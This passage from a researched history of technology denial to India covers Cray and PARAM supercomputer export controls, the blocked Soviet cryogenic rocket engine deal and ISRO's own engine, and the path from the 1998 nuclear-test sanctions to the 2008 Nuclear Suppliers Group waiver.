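The weather program was a harder test. Around 1994 engineers adapted the forecasting centre's Cray software to run on three Indian machines. Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the PARAM version, said it gave inexact results and unstable performance. Bhatkar answered that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. Neither man was neutral, since Bhasin had left C-DAC for the company that sold Crays and Bhatkar still ran C-DAC. But the centre went on to buy more Crays.

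PARAM's exports were also modest. The Washington Post counted 14 buyers by 1993, drawn by a price of about $350,000, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian institutes. In 1996 Martin and Raghuram counted 30 sales, only four of them abroad. The two reports can't both be right about the foreign buyers, but either way India had found a small market.

### The second Cray

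The United States came closer to an outright refusal over the Cray meant for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Cray built the $10 million machine around 1990, but American officials argued for two years over how to keep it out of weapons work. They proposed to station Cray representatives at the institute, but India would not agree and withdrew in December 1992. The computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test spare parts because no one else wanted it.

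Lisa Kjaer, a trade director at Cray, complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. This was a fair argument for withholding the newest Crays, which far outperformed any PARAM, but a poor one for withholding a machine based on 11-year-old technology, since the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful on paper.

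The refusal also reduced Washington's oversight. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence research group built their own parallel computers because the United States would not allow Crays in nuclear or space work, and no American could inspect how the Indian machines were used.

### American sellers return

In April 1995 India itself began to require licences for exports of parallel supercomputers. The United States started reviewing its computer controls that July and eased them markedly for India in October. Siddhartha concluded that "Strength respects strength", and India's progress may well have helped. But the United States also eased its controls for other countries. According to the US General Accounting Office (1998), in January 1996 it raised the performance level above which computer exports needed a licence, and several machines then went to China and Russia without one.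 Ordinary chips were improving so quickly that the old limits would have been hard to justify for any country.

American companies were back in the Indian market by 1996. Even the Bhabha centre planned to buy a Cray for "high-speed jobs", because its own parallel machines would have needed modification. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own designs once they could import supercomputers, and that the United States would then refuse to supply them again. Meanwhile, the company selling Crays hired several of C-DAC's engineers.

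Digital Equipment, another American company, shipped a supercomputer in 1996 to the institute that had waited in vain for one from Cray. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998), published just after India's nuclear tests, criticised the sale and called the institute a key site for missile research.

C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, which ran at 100 gigaflops, in March 1998. The best American computers were about ten times faster, according to Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?* (2015), and each PARAM buyer had to pay for customised software. In Lok Sabha's *Super Computer Deal* (2000), members of parliament asked about the late delivery of an American machine for weather forecasting, and the government denied any breach of contract. The forecasting centre chose Crays again in 2001, 2006 and 2017. By 2019 India's three fastest computers were all Crays, and C-DAC's best ranked seventh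 in the country.

### Indian supercomputing in 2025–26

The government has since tried to shift from buying supercomputers to building them. It started the National Supercomputing Mission in April 2015 with 45 billion rupees for seven years, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025). C-DAC and the Indian Institute of Science run it. The first machine assembled in India under the programme, PARAM Shivay, went to a university in Varanasi, and the prime minister inaugurated three PARAM Rudra systems in September 2024, according to the Department of Science and Technology. C-DAC has also developed its own high-speed network, Trinetra, to connect the processors. Researchers have run more than 10 million computing jobs on the mission's machines, according to the government's press office, PIB.

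India had five of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2025. The fastest of them, C-DAC's AIRAWAT, ranked 188th with a measured speed of 8.5 petaflops, while the leaders exceeded 1,000 petaflops. PARAM Rudra still uses imported Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs.

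## Why was India denied cryogenic rocket engines, and what did the denial cost?

India had a contract to buy Soviet cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to build them, but the United States objected that the sale broke missile-control guidelines. In 1993 Russia, which had inherited the contract and badly needed money, dropped the technology transfer in return for American space business. India bought seven finished rocket stages instead and did not successfully fly one of its own until 2014. Its rocket was already years behind schedule when the United States objected, so the denial explains only part of the delay.

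### Why India wanted the engine

A communications satellite is most useful in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres above the equator. There it keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so a dish on the ground can stay pointed at it. India's INSAT communications satellites weighed about two tonnes. The largest rocket that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) was developing in the 1980s, the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV), could carry only about one tonne towards that orbit. So India paid Western companies to launch its satellites, at $50 million per launch for the first series, according to Down To Earth.

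ISRO's engineers planned to replace the PSLV's top two stages with a single cryogenic one. A 2014 history of the project in the Indian magazine Frontline calls this the simplest and cheapest way to lift a two-tonne satellite. The new rocket became the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV).

The advantage of hydrogen is the speed of its exhaust. The Wire's *Why ISRO's New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget* gives 4.55 kilometres a second for hydrogen burned with oxygen, against 3.42 for the propellants in the PSLV's second stage. The difference matters more than it seems to, because a rocket has to carry its own fuel. The share of a rocket's starting mass that remains after it has gained a given speed is

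remaining share = e^(−speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

If an upper stage has to add 4.5 kilometres a second, 37 per cent of the starting mass remains after the burn with hydrogen, compared with 27 per cent with the older propellants. For a stage and satellite that together weigh 20 tonnes at ignition, the difference is about two tonnes, the weight of an INSAT satellite. Hydrogen's bulky tanks use up some of that gain.

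Cryogenic engines are very difficult to build. Hydrogen is liquid only below about −253°C and oxygen below about −184°C. Ordinary metals turn brittle at such temperatures, and hydrogen leaks through very small gaps. Fast pumps have to force both liquids into the combustion chamber, and Indian engineers expected the pumps to be among the hardest parts to develop.

### False starts and foreign offers

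In 1971 a team of seven in India started work on a semi-cryogenic engine, which burns kerosene with liquid oxygen and is simpler than a fully cryogenic one. Vikram Sarabhai, the founder of the Indian space programme, approved the project but died soon afterwards, and ISRO closed it after a reorganisation in 1974. By then ISRO had turned to the French Viking engine, which uses propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. In the mid-1970s the French manufacturer offered ISRO its cryogenic engine technology for 10 million rupees. ISRO declined because it did not want to take engineers away from the PSLV.

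In December 1982 ISRO's chairman, Satish Dhawan, set up a new study team. A year later the team submitted a 15-volume report recommending that India build an engine with 10 tonnes of thrust. Money for a laboratory and a small test engine came only in 1986. By then ISRO was reconsidering, because it estimated that developing the full engine on its own would take about 15 years and that importing the technology would cut this to six.

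None of the Western offers led to a deal. Japan refused to share its engine, and talks with the United States over the RL-10 failed. The American company General Dynamics also made an offer that India could not afford, according to a 2024 article by Prasad, Jishnu K and Girish Kumar R in *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*. France now asked for 10 billion rupees, a thousand times its earlier price, and apparently wanted to restrict commercial launches. ISRO was still inclined to accept, but the finance ministry refused.

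### The 1991 contract

ISRO then turned to the Soviet Union. In January 1991 it signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology, for two flight-ready cryogenic stages, an option on three more, and the technology to make its own. The engine gave 7.5 tonnes of thrust and came from a cancelled Soviet programme to land people on the Moon, according to Flight International. Glavkosmos adapted the stage for India. Its chairman told the Indian journalist Subramanian that no other engine in the world had the same specifications.

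The price was 2.35 billion rupees, which Frontline converts to $128 million at the exchange rate of the time. Other accounts range from about $100 million to $350 million. Russia's space chief used the highest figure in 1993. It is hard to reconcile with the rupee price, though he may have been counting later orders.

Two months earlier, the Indian government had approved 7.56 billion rupees for the GSLV with an Indian engine of 12 tonnes' thrust. Buying the Soviet stage meant setting that engine aside. India planned to fly the imported stages first and then replace them with identical ones made in India. The Press Trust of India reported in June 1992 that ISRO intended to build every engine from the third onward.

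ISRO had reason to expect American sanctions. The MTCR had existed since 1987, and in November 1990 the United States had made sanctions mandatory for sales that broke MTCR guidelines. S. Chandrashekar, an official in ISRO's launch vehicle office, saw that the deal would trigger sanctions and that the failing Soviet Union could not resist American pressure. He later said that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me", according to a 2026 opinion piece in The Week that puts much of the blame on ISRO.

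### The sanctions of May 1992

Russia kept changing its position through the spring of 1992. On 18 April President Boris Yeltsin suspended the transfer under threat of American sanctions. Ten days later Russia promised to resume it. On 5 May a senior Russian official assured India of his government's commitment, but said that Moscow would invite neutral experts to examine the deal.

On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both Glavkosmos and ISRO (Sood misremembers the year as 1993). For two years, according to the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), neither organisation could receive US-licensed exports, sell anything to the United States or win American government contracts. The department maintained that all the MTCR's members had found the sale inconsistent with their guidelines, and said the United States might waive the sanctions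 if the two sides cancelled the deal.

Indian officials replied that the engine was for launching satellites. The department's deputy spokesman, Richard Boucher, answered that the technology was "virtually identical" whatever its purpose, and that "there's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes" (Scherr, 1992, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*).

On the text of the guidelines, Washington was right. They put liquid-fuelled engines in the most restricted category if their total impulse, meaning thrust multiplied by burning time, reaches 1.1 million newton-seconds. For the Soviet stage this can be worked out from 12 tonnes of propellant and the exhaust speed given above:

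12,000 kg × 4,550 m/s ≈ 55 million newton-seconds

That is about 50 times the limit. Prasad and colleagues argue that the engine was exempt because it was part of a larger rocket stage, but the guidelines also restrict complete stages, so that argument doesn't help India much. India's better argument was the regime's statement that it was "not designed to impede national space programs". But that assurance covered only programmes that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, and the United States thought India's programme could contribute.

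India could also point out that neither it nor Russia belonged to the group, so they had broken no promise to it, and that the penalties came from American law. An American official said on the day that he did not know whether any other member would also impose sanctions.

The bans themselves probably did limited damage. According to a news report that month, a State Department spokeswoman said the United States had licensed fewer than half a dozen exports of dual-use items to ISRO. In late June ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, described the deal as "very much on" and gave 1995 as the delivery date. Moscow's view of the threat of further penalties mattered more, because Russia's space industry was running out of money.

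### Russia changes its mind

Russia adopted export controls in line with the MTCR guidelines in January 1993. At talks in Moscow that July, it offered India either the engines without the technology or cheap launches on Russian rockets, according to Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* (1993). India at first found both offers unacceptable. On 16 July the Russian foreign ministry gave the Indian ambassador a paper invoking force majeure, a clause that excuses a party from a contract when events beyond its control prevent it from carrying it out.

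Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao reported this to parliament in August. The Russian paper cited "unforeseen circumstances". The collapse of the Soviet Union may have been unforeseen, but the MTCR was almost four years old when Glavkosmos signed, and the American sanctions law was already in force.

Russia's space chief, Yuri Koptev, was more candid about the reasons. *Russia's selfish volte face* (India Environment Portal, 1993) reports that he estimated at a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from the Indian contract. Dropping the contract would also remove a possible competitor in satellite launches. If the contract was worth nearer $128 million, as the rupee price suggests, the financial case for dropping it was even stronger.

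The American offer took shape in September 1993, in talks between Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. The United States would buy $400 million of Russian goods and services over four years for the space station programme. Russia could also launch nine geostationary satellites for foreign customers through 2000, provided its prices stayed within 7.5 per cent of Western ones. In return, Russia committed to the MTCR guidelines.

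The Russian press was hostile. *Pravda* asked which customers would trust Russia in future if it was "so dependent on Uncle Sam". Space analysts in Moscow thought India might claim as much as $500 million in compensation.

India renegotiated the deal rather than cancel it because, according to Frontline, Russia was its main arms supplier. Under the revised terms, India would get four flight-ready stages rather than two, plus two mock-ups for ground work, for the original price. It could buy three more stages at $3 million each, and it did.

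The two extra stages were a poor exchange for the technology. At $3 million each, they were worth about $6 million, in a contract of well over $100 million. The comparison is rough, since the main price also covered adapting the stage for India. But it suggests that most of what India had wanted to buy was knowledge, and that Russia kept the money when it withheld that knowledge.

Russia later insisted on payment in dollars. Flight International reported that this doubled the price to $202 million. The government's figure is lower. In Lok Sabha's *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010), a minister put the total for all seven stages at 4 billion rupees, or about $129 million at the 1994 exchange rate. That is almost exactly the dollar value of the original contract, so most of the increase seems to have come from the rupee's fall.

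### Could India have used the engine in a missile?

The claim that India would put this engine in a missile was weak. A missile has to be ready at short notice, but liquid hydrogen boils away and can't sit in a rocket for long. In 1993, a group of 60 scientists, many of them American, argued that no country had ever powered a ballistic missile with a hydrogen engine. They said fuelling could take up to three months. That looks exaggerated, since The Wire reports that it takes days, but even that would give an enemy more than enough time to destroy the missile on its launch pad.

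ISRO had also acquired an engine better suited to missiles years earlier. France had licensed its Viking engine technology to India before the MTCR existed, and the Viking's propellants can be stored at ordinary temperatures. If India had wanted to build a powerful liquid-fuelled missile, it could have started with the Viking.

The United States was suspicious because India had already used part of another space rocket in a missile. On 22 May 1989 India tested the Agni, which was designed to carry a one-tonne payload about 2,400 kilometres, far enough to reach southern China. CSIS's *Agni-I* reports that the missile's solid-fuelled first stage came from the SLV-3, India's first satellite launcher. FAS's *Agni* describes this as the first time India had used a component of its civilian space programme directly for a military purpose.

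*India's Missiles* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1989) traces the overlap to the 1960s. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who later designed the Agni, trained for four months in the United States and visited the site where NASA launched its small Scout rocket. In 1965 India asked NASA for help building its own version. NASA warned that transferring the technology would need State Department approval, but it sent unclassified design reports. Kalam later built the SLV-3, which was almost identical to the Scout in length, number of stages and payload. West Germany later tested a model of the SLV-3's first stage in a wind tunnel and taught Indian engineers about rocket guidance and heat-resistant materials. The article infers from the matching processors and dates that the Agni's guidance also came from German work, though India had not described the system.

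By 1991 suppliers had good reason to distrust a promise of civilian use. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had described the Agni as "an R&D vehicle, not a weapons system", much as his mother's government had described the 1974 nuclear explosion as peaceful. The cryogenic contract would also have given India drawings, production equipment and training as well as an engine. Anyone who learned to fit a heavy upper stage to a large rocket could use some of that skill on a long-range missile.

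The revised deal makes more sense if Washington's concern was the know-how, because India could have kept using it to build more stages after the ones it bought had each flown once. If Washington had feared the engines themselves, it should have objected more strongly to seven stages than to two.

In 1992 Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project told a congressional committee that India would convert its space rockets "freely to ballistic missiles" once it had the Russian technology. Speier's 2006 article *U.S. Space Aid to India* opposed closer space cooperation, citing years of reports that India was planning an intercontinental missile called Surya, which would use the PSLV's solid stages and possibly the Russian cryogenic stage on top. By his own analysis, though, Surya would have been a poor weapon. At up to 275 tonnes it would have been the largest intercontinental missile in the world,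 and it would have taken so long to launch that an enemy would be tempted to strike first. India has never fielded it, and its later Agni missiles burn solid fuel, so the fear that India would use cryogenic engines in missiles looks misplaced.

### Was the real motive commercial?

Many Indians thought at the time that India was denied the engines to protect American launch companies from competition. ISRO's scientists expected to earn $100 million from a single foreign order to build and launch a satellite, and American companies sold launches in the same market. *Moscow News* blamed the denial on "a US aerospace lobby that does not want to lose jobs".

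Some evidence supported the suspicion. Two days after the sanctions, the State Department admitted that a private American firm had discussed selling India a rocket engine only months before. The department's spokeswoman said the firm had dropped the idea on its own. Nobody can now tell whether it would have received a licence. Zaborsky (2000) finds that Washington's limits on Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian satellite launches protected American launch companies from subsidised competition and also gave the government a way to reward good behaviour on missile exports, including Russia's dealings with India.

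But the bargain is difficult to explain as protection for American industry. To stop India from acquiring an engine, Washington let Russia, a stronger competitor, into the commercial launch market. Russia had large rockets that worked, while India had not yet flown even the PSLV successfully.

The timing also suggests that the United States was concerned about missiles. Soon after the Agni test in 1989, the United States cancelled a $1.2 million sale to India of equipment for simulating the stresses on a re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that returns through the atmosphere. That decision came more than a year before the Glavkosmos contract, and no launch company stood to gain from it. Commercial interest explains Russia's behaviour much better than America's, and Koptev admitted as much.

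### Twenty years to an Indian engine

In 1994 the Indian government approved 3.35 billion rupees, then worth $108 million, to develop a cryogenic stage in India. The project was to set up the necessary plant and produce two flight-ready stages. A minister told parliament that the stage would be ready for testing by the end of 1998, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*.

ISRO started with its own studies, the small test engine from the 1980s, and a hydrogen plant at Mahendragiri in southern India. It also seems to have obtained much of the Soviet design before the technology transfer ended. India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance* (1993) mentions reports that about 80 per cent of the drawings had arrived. According to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, an ISRO scientist also said in September 1993 that they had received drawings. The finished engine,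 the CE-7.5, followed the Russian design closely enough that The Wire describes it as having "Soviet heritage".

ISRO had drawings but still had to learn how to make the parts. Prasad and colleagues report that it took a long time to master vacuum brazing, a way of joining metal parts without air, which it needed for the combustion chamber. The engineers also had to develop igniters, pumps and special alloys. Visits from Russian specialists would presumably have saved them much of this trouble, but the revised contract had removed that help.

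The Indian stage first flew on 15 April 2010 and failed. A small pump feeding liquid hydrogen to the engine started about 294 seconds after lift-off, ran normally for 0.9 seconds and then stopped. This cut off the engine's fuel, and the rocket and its satellite were lost. *India may seek international help on cryogenic engine* (Clark, 2010) puts the development cost by then at $70 million. That October, ISRO's chairman, K. Radhakrishnan, would not rule out asking Russia for help again.

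A fuel leak in the conventional second stage stopped a second attempt during the countdown in August 2013. On 5 January 2014 the rocket finally put its satellite into orbit with an Indian cryogenic engine.

ISRO was already developing a larger cryogenic engine, the CE-20. It chose a simpler design that wastes a little fuel but lets engineers test the main parts separately. The CE-20 powers the top stage of a heavier rocket, the GSLV Mark III. The rocket first flew with this engine in June 2017 and launched the Chandrayaan-2 Moon mission in July 2019. It can lift about four tonnes towards geostationary orbit, roughly double what the first GSLV carried.

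### How much of the delay came from the denial?

How long the denial delayed the first GSLV launch depends on which schedule one uses, because ISRO kept changing the date. In 1984–85 it expected to launch in 1991. A year later it expected 1992, and by 1986–87 it was aiming for 1993–94. By 1991–92, before the sanctions, the date had slipped to 1995–96.

| Milestone | Target | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
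| First GSLV launch | 1991 (set in 1984–85) | April 2001 | About 10 years |
| First GSLV launch | 1995–96 (last target before the sanctions) | April 2001 | 5 to 6 years |
| First flight of an Indian cryogenic stage | 2000 (set in the mid-1990s) | April 2010, failed | About 10 years |
| First successful flight of an Indian cryogenic stage | 2000 (set in the mid-1990s) | January 2014 | About 14 years |

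Four or five years of the ten-year delay to the first launch had built up before the United States acted. Some of the rest would have happened anyway, because the GSLV's main stages came from the PSLV, which was running about four years late by 1992.

The denial more clearly delayed the Indian engine, though no one can measure exactly by how much. If ISRO had been right that imported technology would take six years to absorb, India could have had its own engine by 1997, 17 years earlier than it did. That estimate was probably optimistic, since Mitsubishi in Japan took ten years to develop an operational cryogenic engine even with licensed American technology. At that pace, India would have finished in 2001, about 13 years earlier than it did. Both estimates assume that Glavkosmos would have delivered everything it promised while the Russian economy was collapsing.

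The financial cost is easier to estimate. India paid 4 billion rupees for the Russian stages and approved 3.35 billion for its own, a total of about 7.4 billion against an original contract of 2.35 billion. Inflation and the falling rupee account for part of the difference, and India would have had to spend some money on factories and test stands anyway. It also kept paying foreign companies to launch satellites that the GSLV could not yet carry. The denial accounts for only part of this expense, since Down To Earth calculated in 1992 that even with Russian help, the GSLV would have been ready in time for only the last of the five INSAT-2 satellites.

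### What the Russian stages made possible

Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation* points out that India could fly the GSLV only with Russian-supplied top stages until its own engine worked. India used six of the seven stages Russia supplied.

| Launch | Satellite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | GSAT-1 | Reached a lower orbit than planned |
| May 2003 | GSAT-2 | Success |
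| September 2004 | EDUSAT | Success |
| July 2006 | INSAT-4C | Lost when a strap-on booster failed |
| September 2007 | INSAT-4CR | Reached a slightly wrong orbit |
| December 2010 | GSAT-5P | Lost |

Frontline counts only the 2003 and 2004 flights as successes. It attributes two of the four failures to the Russian stage and the other two to India's strap-on boosters. Clark, however, describes the problems on the 2001 and 2007 flights as minor. By either count, imported engines did not make the rocket reliable. The two outright losses cost 2.56 billion and 2.25 billion rupees, according to Prasad and colleagues, so together they cost more than all seven Russian stages.

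The flights did let ISRO test the rest of the rocket while it worked on the engine. According to The Wire, the heavier Mark III might not have flown until 2020 or later without the Russian stages.

India still wanted more lifting power after the Mark III entered service. The Space Review's *Is ISRO's "cryogenic curse" finally over?* noted in 2019 that ISRO could launch only some of its heavy communications satellites and was developing a semi-cryogenic engine, a type it had abandoned in 1974. In December 2025, Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* reported that Russia had offered a semi-cryogenic engine with about 200 tonnes of thrust, this time with full transfer of the technology.

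## How did India move from the 1998 sanctions to the 2008 nuclear waiver?

The United States imposed sanctions on India for testing nuclear weapons in 1998, and ten years later it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to let India buy reactors and uranium. India had agreed to open most of its power reactors to inspectors, continue its halt on testing and follow the group's export rules, but it had not given up its weapons or signed the NPT. The waiver ended India's uranium shortage but brought in few foreign reactors, partly because of a law India passed in 2010.

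### The sanctions of May 1998

India tested three nuclear devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Senior American officials learned of the first tests from CNN, as Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recalls in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004).

The Glenn Amendment, a 1994 law named after the senator who had fought the Tarapur fuel shipments, required the President to impose sanctions on any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that set off a nuclear device. India counted as one because Congress had used the NPT's definition. Grimmett (2001), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, notes that no president had used the law before and that it contained no procedure for lifting the sanctions. President Bill Clinton could have delayed the sanctions for 30 days, but he signed the order on 13 May.

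The sanctions stopped most American aid, arms sales, government-backed credit and bank loans to the Indian government. The law also required Washington to oppose most lending to India by bodies such as the World Bank. The United States held less than 18 per cent of the votes there, but the other large industrial democracies took the same position. Together they postponed $1.17 billion of loans to India but allowed loans for basic needs such as schools and clean water. Japan also cancelled $1.2 billion of its own development loans.

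India felt the sanctions mainly through private investors. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, found that net capital inflows in April to June 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to about 1 per cent of India's national income. Some of the drop came from the Asian financial crisis and from an Indian budget that investors disliked. But Indian shares also moved with news of the sanctions, falling almost 10 per cent against other Asian markets just after the United States published the details and rising about 12 per cent after the Senate first voted to soften them.

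The government made up the loss by selling over $4 billion of "Resurgent India Bonds" to Indians living abroad, and by October its foreign reserves were higher than before the tests. Aid payments hardly fell, because the sanctions blocked new loans but lenders kept paying out on old ones. Morrow and Carriere called the overall effect "marginal" but not negligible, and thought it would have grown if the sanctions had lasted several years. Pakistan, which held its own tests later in May, suffered far more because it depended on the International Monetary Fund.

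The Indian government put the sanctions' total cost to India at about $1.5 billion for 1998, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999). That was only about a third of 1 per cent of national income. Using its own economic model, the commission estimated that reimposing the sanctions would cost India $320 million and the United States $161 million. American companies also complained that buyers had come to see them as unreliable suppliers.

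### The Entity List

In November 1998 the Commerce Department put 40 Indian organisations and many of their subordinate units on its Entity List. It refused almost all exports to government nuclear and missile bodies, including goods on no control list, but made an exception for parts needed to keep American airliners safe. Military bodies lost access only to controlled goods.

Talbott (1998) defended Washington's list of targets in *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh (Draft)*, telling India's chief negotiator that naming them would do less harm than leaving exporters to guess. He also acknowledged that about a dozen Indian researchers had lost their places in American programmes, but objected to Indian newspapers calling this expulsion. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, India's defence minister, George Fernandes, said India was too big for "a carrot-and-stick treatment".

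The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) acknowledged that no other country had imposed controls on dual-use goods similar to the list's. Indian laboratories could still buy many of these goods from Europe or Japan, subject to the older supplier-group rules.

### "Nuclear apartheid" and the reply to it

Jaswant Singh, the negotiator to whom Talbott was writing, defended the tests in an essay in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. The essay gave India's complaint its most famous phrase, "nuclear apartheid".

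Jaswant Singh (1998) argued in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that Western governments kept nuclear weapons because they believed deterrence prevented war. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He also argued that most of the world already had nuclear protection. Russia and the Western powers covered the northern hemisphere "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", the United States also protected Japan, South Korea and Australia, and China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

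Singh argued that India tested when it did because two treaties had closed off its options. For years India had kept the ability to build a bomb without openly doing so. In his view, the indefinite extension of the NPT in 1995 made the five recognised arsenals permanently legitimate. In 1996 negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which could not take effect until 44 named countries, including India, had joined. Singh considered this requirement coercive. China was also helping Pakistan with nuclear weapons and missiles, and nobody was punishing China for it.

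Singh's essay has little to do with technology denial. He did not mention the refused fuel, supercomputer or rocket engines. On exports, he complained that the great powers had been too lenient with China, Pakistan's supplier, so he was asking for stricter enforcement. He used "nuclear apartheid" to describe limits on who may have a nuclear deterrent, and Indians later applied the phrase to the supplier groups as well.

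In *U.S. Diplomacy in South Asia*, Talbott (1998) gave the American answer that November. He accepted that the five powers' monopoly "might look discriminatory" from India, but argued that Washington had to keep faith with the many countries that could have built the bomb and had chosen not to. Recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state, he said, would encourage others to "blast" their way to the same status. He added that the United States and Russia had dismantled or deactivated 18,000 warheads. He also warned that India and Pakistan had less room for error than the Cold War rivals because they shared a border and had already fought three wars.

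Some Indians rejected the argument too. A critic writing in Himal, a South Asian magazine, pointed out that India's relations with China had improved over the previous decade and that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent".

Singh also overstated how much of the world was under nuclear protection. He counted all of Latin America as sheltered by the American deterrent through the Organization of American States, which has no nuclear guarantee. Brazil and Argentina had given up their nuclear ambitions without one, but unlike India, neither had a nuclear-armed neighbour with which it had fought a war. Talbott's best argument was about the effect on other countries, and it gave India little reason to think it would be safer without the bomb.

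### Why the sanctions did not last

Congress first eased the sanctions to help American farmers, restoring farm credits in July 1998, a day before bids were due on a wheat sale to Pakistan. In October it let the President waive many of the financial sanctions for a year, and Clinton did so after India and Pakistan had promised not to test again. A year later Congress gave him permanent power to waive all of these sanctions. It also said that controls on nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organisations did not serve American security. In March 2000, just before Clinton visited India, his officials removed 51 Indian names from the Entity List (Federal Register, 2000).

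By August 2001 George W. Bush's new administration was preparing to drop most of the remaining sanctions, mainly for India's benefit. Joe Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged it to do so. After the attacks of 11 September, Washington urgently needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and on 22 September Bush waived the remaining nuclear-test sanctions on both countries. The attacks explain the timing and why Pakistan benefited, but relief for India was coming anyway. The Commerce Department's *India and Pakistan* (2001), the rule that carried out the waiver, removed many more Indian organisations from the Entity List but kept several nuclear, space and missile bodies on it.

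Talbott and Singh had meanwhile met 14 times. The United States asked India to sign the CTBT, stop producing material for bombs, limit its missiles, tighten its export controls and talk to Pakistan. India kept to its halt on testing and tightened its export controls, but it never signed the treaty, stopped producing bomb material or accepted outside limits on its missiles. The request to sign the CTBT became much less persuasive in October 1999, when the US Senate voted the treaty down. Talbott later conceded that Singh had come closer to achieving his aim than Talbott had to achieving his own. He thought India had planned to wait until Washington got tired and accepted a nuclear-armed India.

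### The bargain of 2005

Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a nuclear deal in Washington on 18 July 2005. Their *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005) presented it as part of a global partnership between democracies. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the suppliers' rules. India would take on "the same responsibilities and practices" as other advanced nuclear countries and get the same benefits (quoted in Farooq, *Joining the Club*). The wording avoided calling India a nuclear-weapon state, a status the NPT did not allow it, but treated it much like one.

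Opening nuclear trade with India broke with almost thirty years of American policy. India needed uranium for its reactors. Bush's officials spoke of clean energy and of bringing India closer to the non-proliferation system, but they also wanted a counterweight to China. Talbott, in *Good Day for India, Bad Day for Non-Proliferation*, thought this aim had made the administration readier to grant India special treatment. India's nuclear behaviour had not changed enough since 1998 to explain the reversal, so the wish to counterbalance China probably mattered most.

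It took more than three years to carry out the deal, because each step depended on another government or institution.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | India publishes its plan to separate civilian from military plants |
| December 2006 | Bush signs the Hyde Act, which allows nuclear trade with India |
| July 2007 | The two governments finish their bilateral agreement |
| August 2008 | The IAEA's board approves an inspection agreement |
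| September 2008 | The NSG grants the waiver |
| October 2008 | The US Congress approves the bilateral agreement, and the two governments sign it |

Under the separation plan, India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent inspection by 2014. Six of the 14 were foreign-supplied reactors that were already under inspection or would have been anyway, so the plan added only eight, all Indian-built. The other eight power reactors and the fast breeder programme would stay outside inspection, and India alone would decide whether a future reactor was civilian.

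The Hyde Act removed the American demand for full-scope safeguards in India's case, but it provided for cooperation to stop if India conducted another nuclear test. It also called on India to support American efforts to restrain Iran's nuclear programme, which angered many Indians. Manmohan Singh's government replied that the act bound only the United States.

India's negotiators remembered the Tarapur cut-off and wanted protection against another. The United States agreed to help India build a fuel reserve and, if deliveries stopped, to bring together other suppliers such as Russia and France. India also got a line in the preamble of its IAEA agreement allowing it to take undefined "corrective measures" if foreign fuel ran out. Critics feared that India would use this line to end inspections, though the body of the agreement gave little room for that.

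The deal nearly failed in India. The communist parties, whose votes kept Manmohan Singh in power, thought it would tie the country to Washington and withdrew their support in July 2008. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had ordered the 1998 tests, also opposed it, arguing that it would stop India from testing again. The government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. Denial had not united Indians in wanting to end their isolation, as the close vote shows. They disagreed about whether access on American terms would bring autonomy or another kind of dependence.

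### The vote in Vienna

Any one of the 45 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked the waiver. A first meeting in August 2008 failed. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland wanted an automatic end to trade if India tested a nuclear weapon, a regular review, and a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material. These six countries had no nuclear weapons and had accepted full inspection themselves, and they saw no reason to give India easier terms.

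The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again on 4 September. The next day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement reaffirming the country's halt on nuclear testing. The Americans lobbied the holdouts by telephone through the last night, and Indian officials complained that China was trying to delay a decision. The group adopted the waiver on 6 September, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

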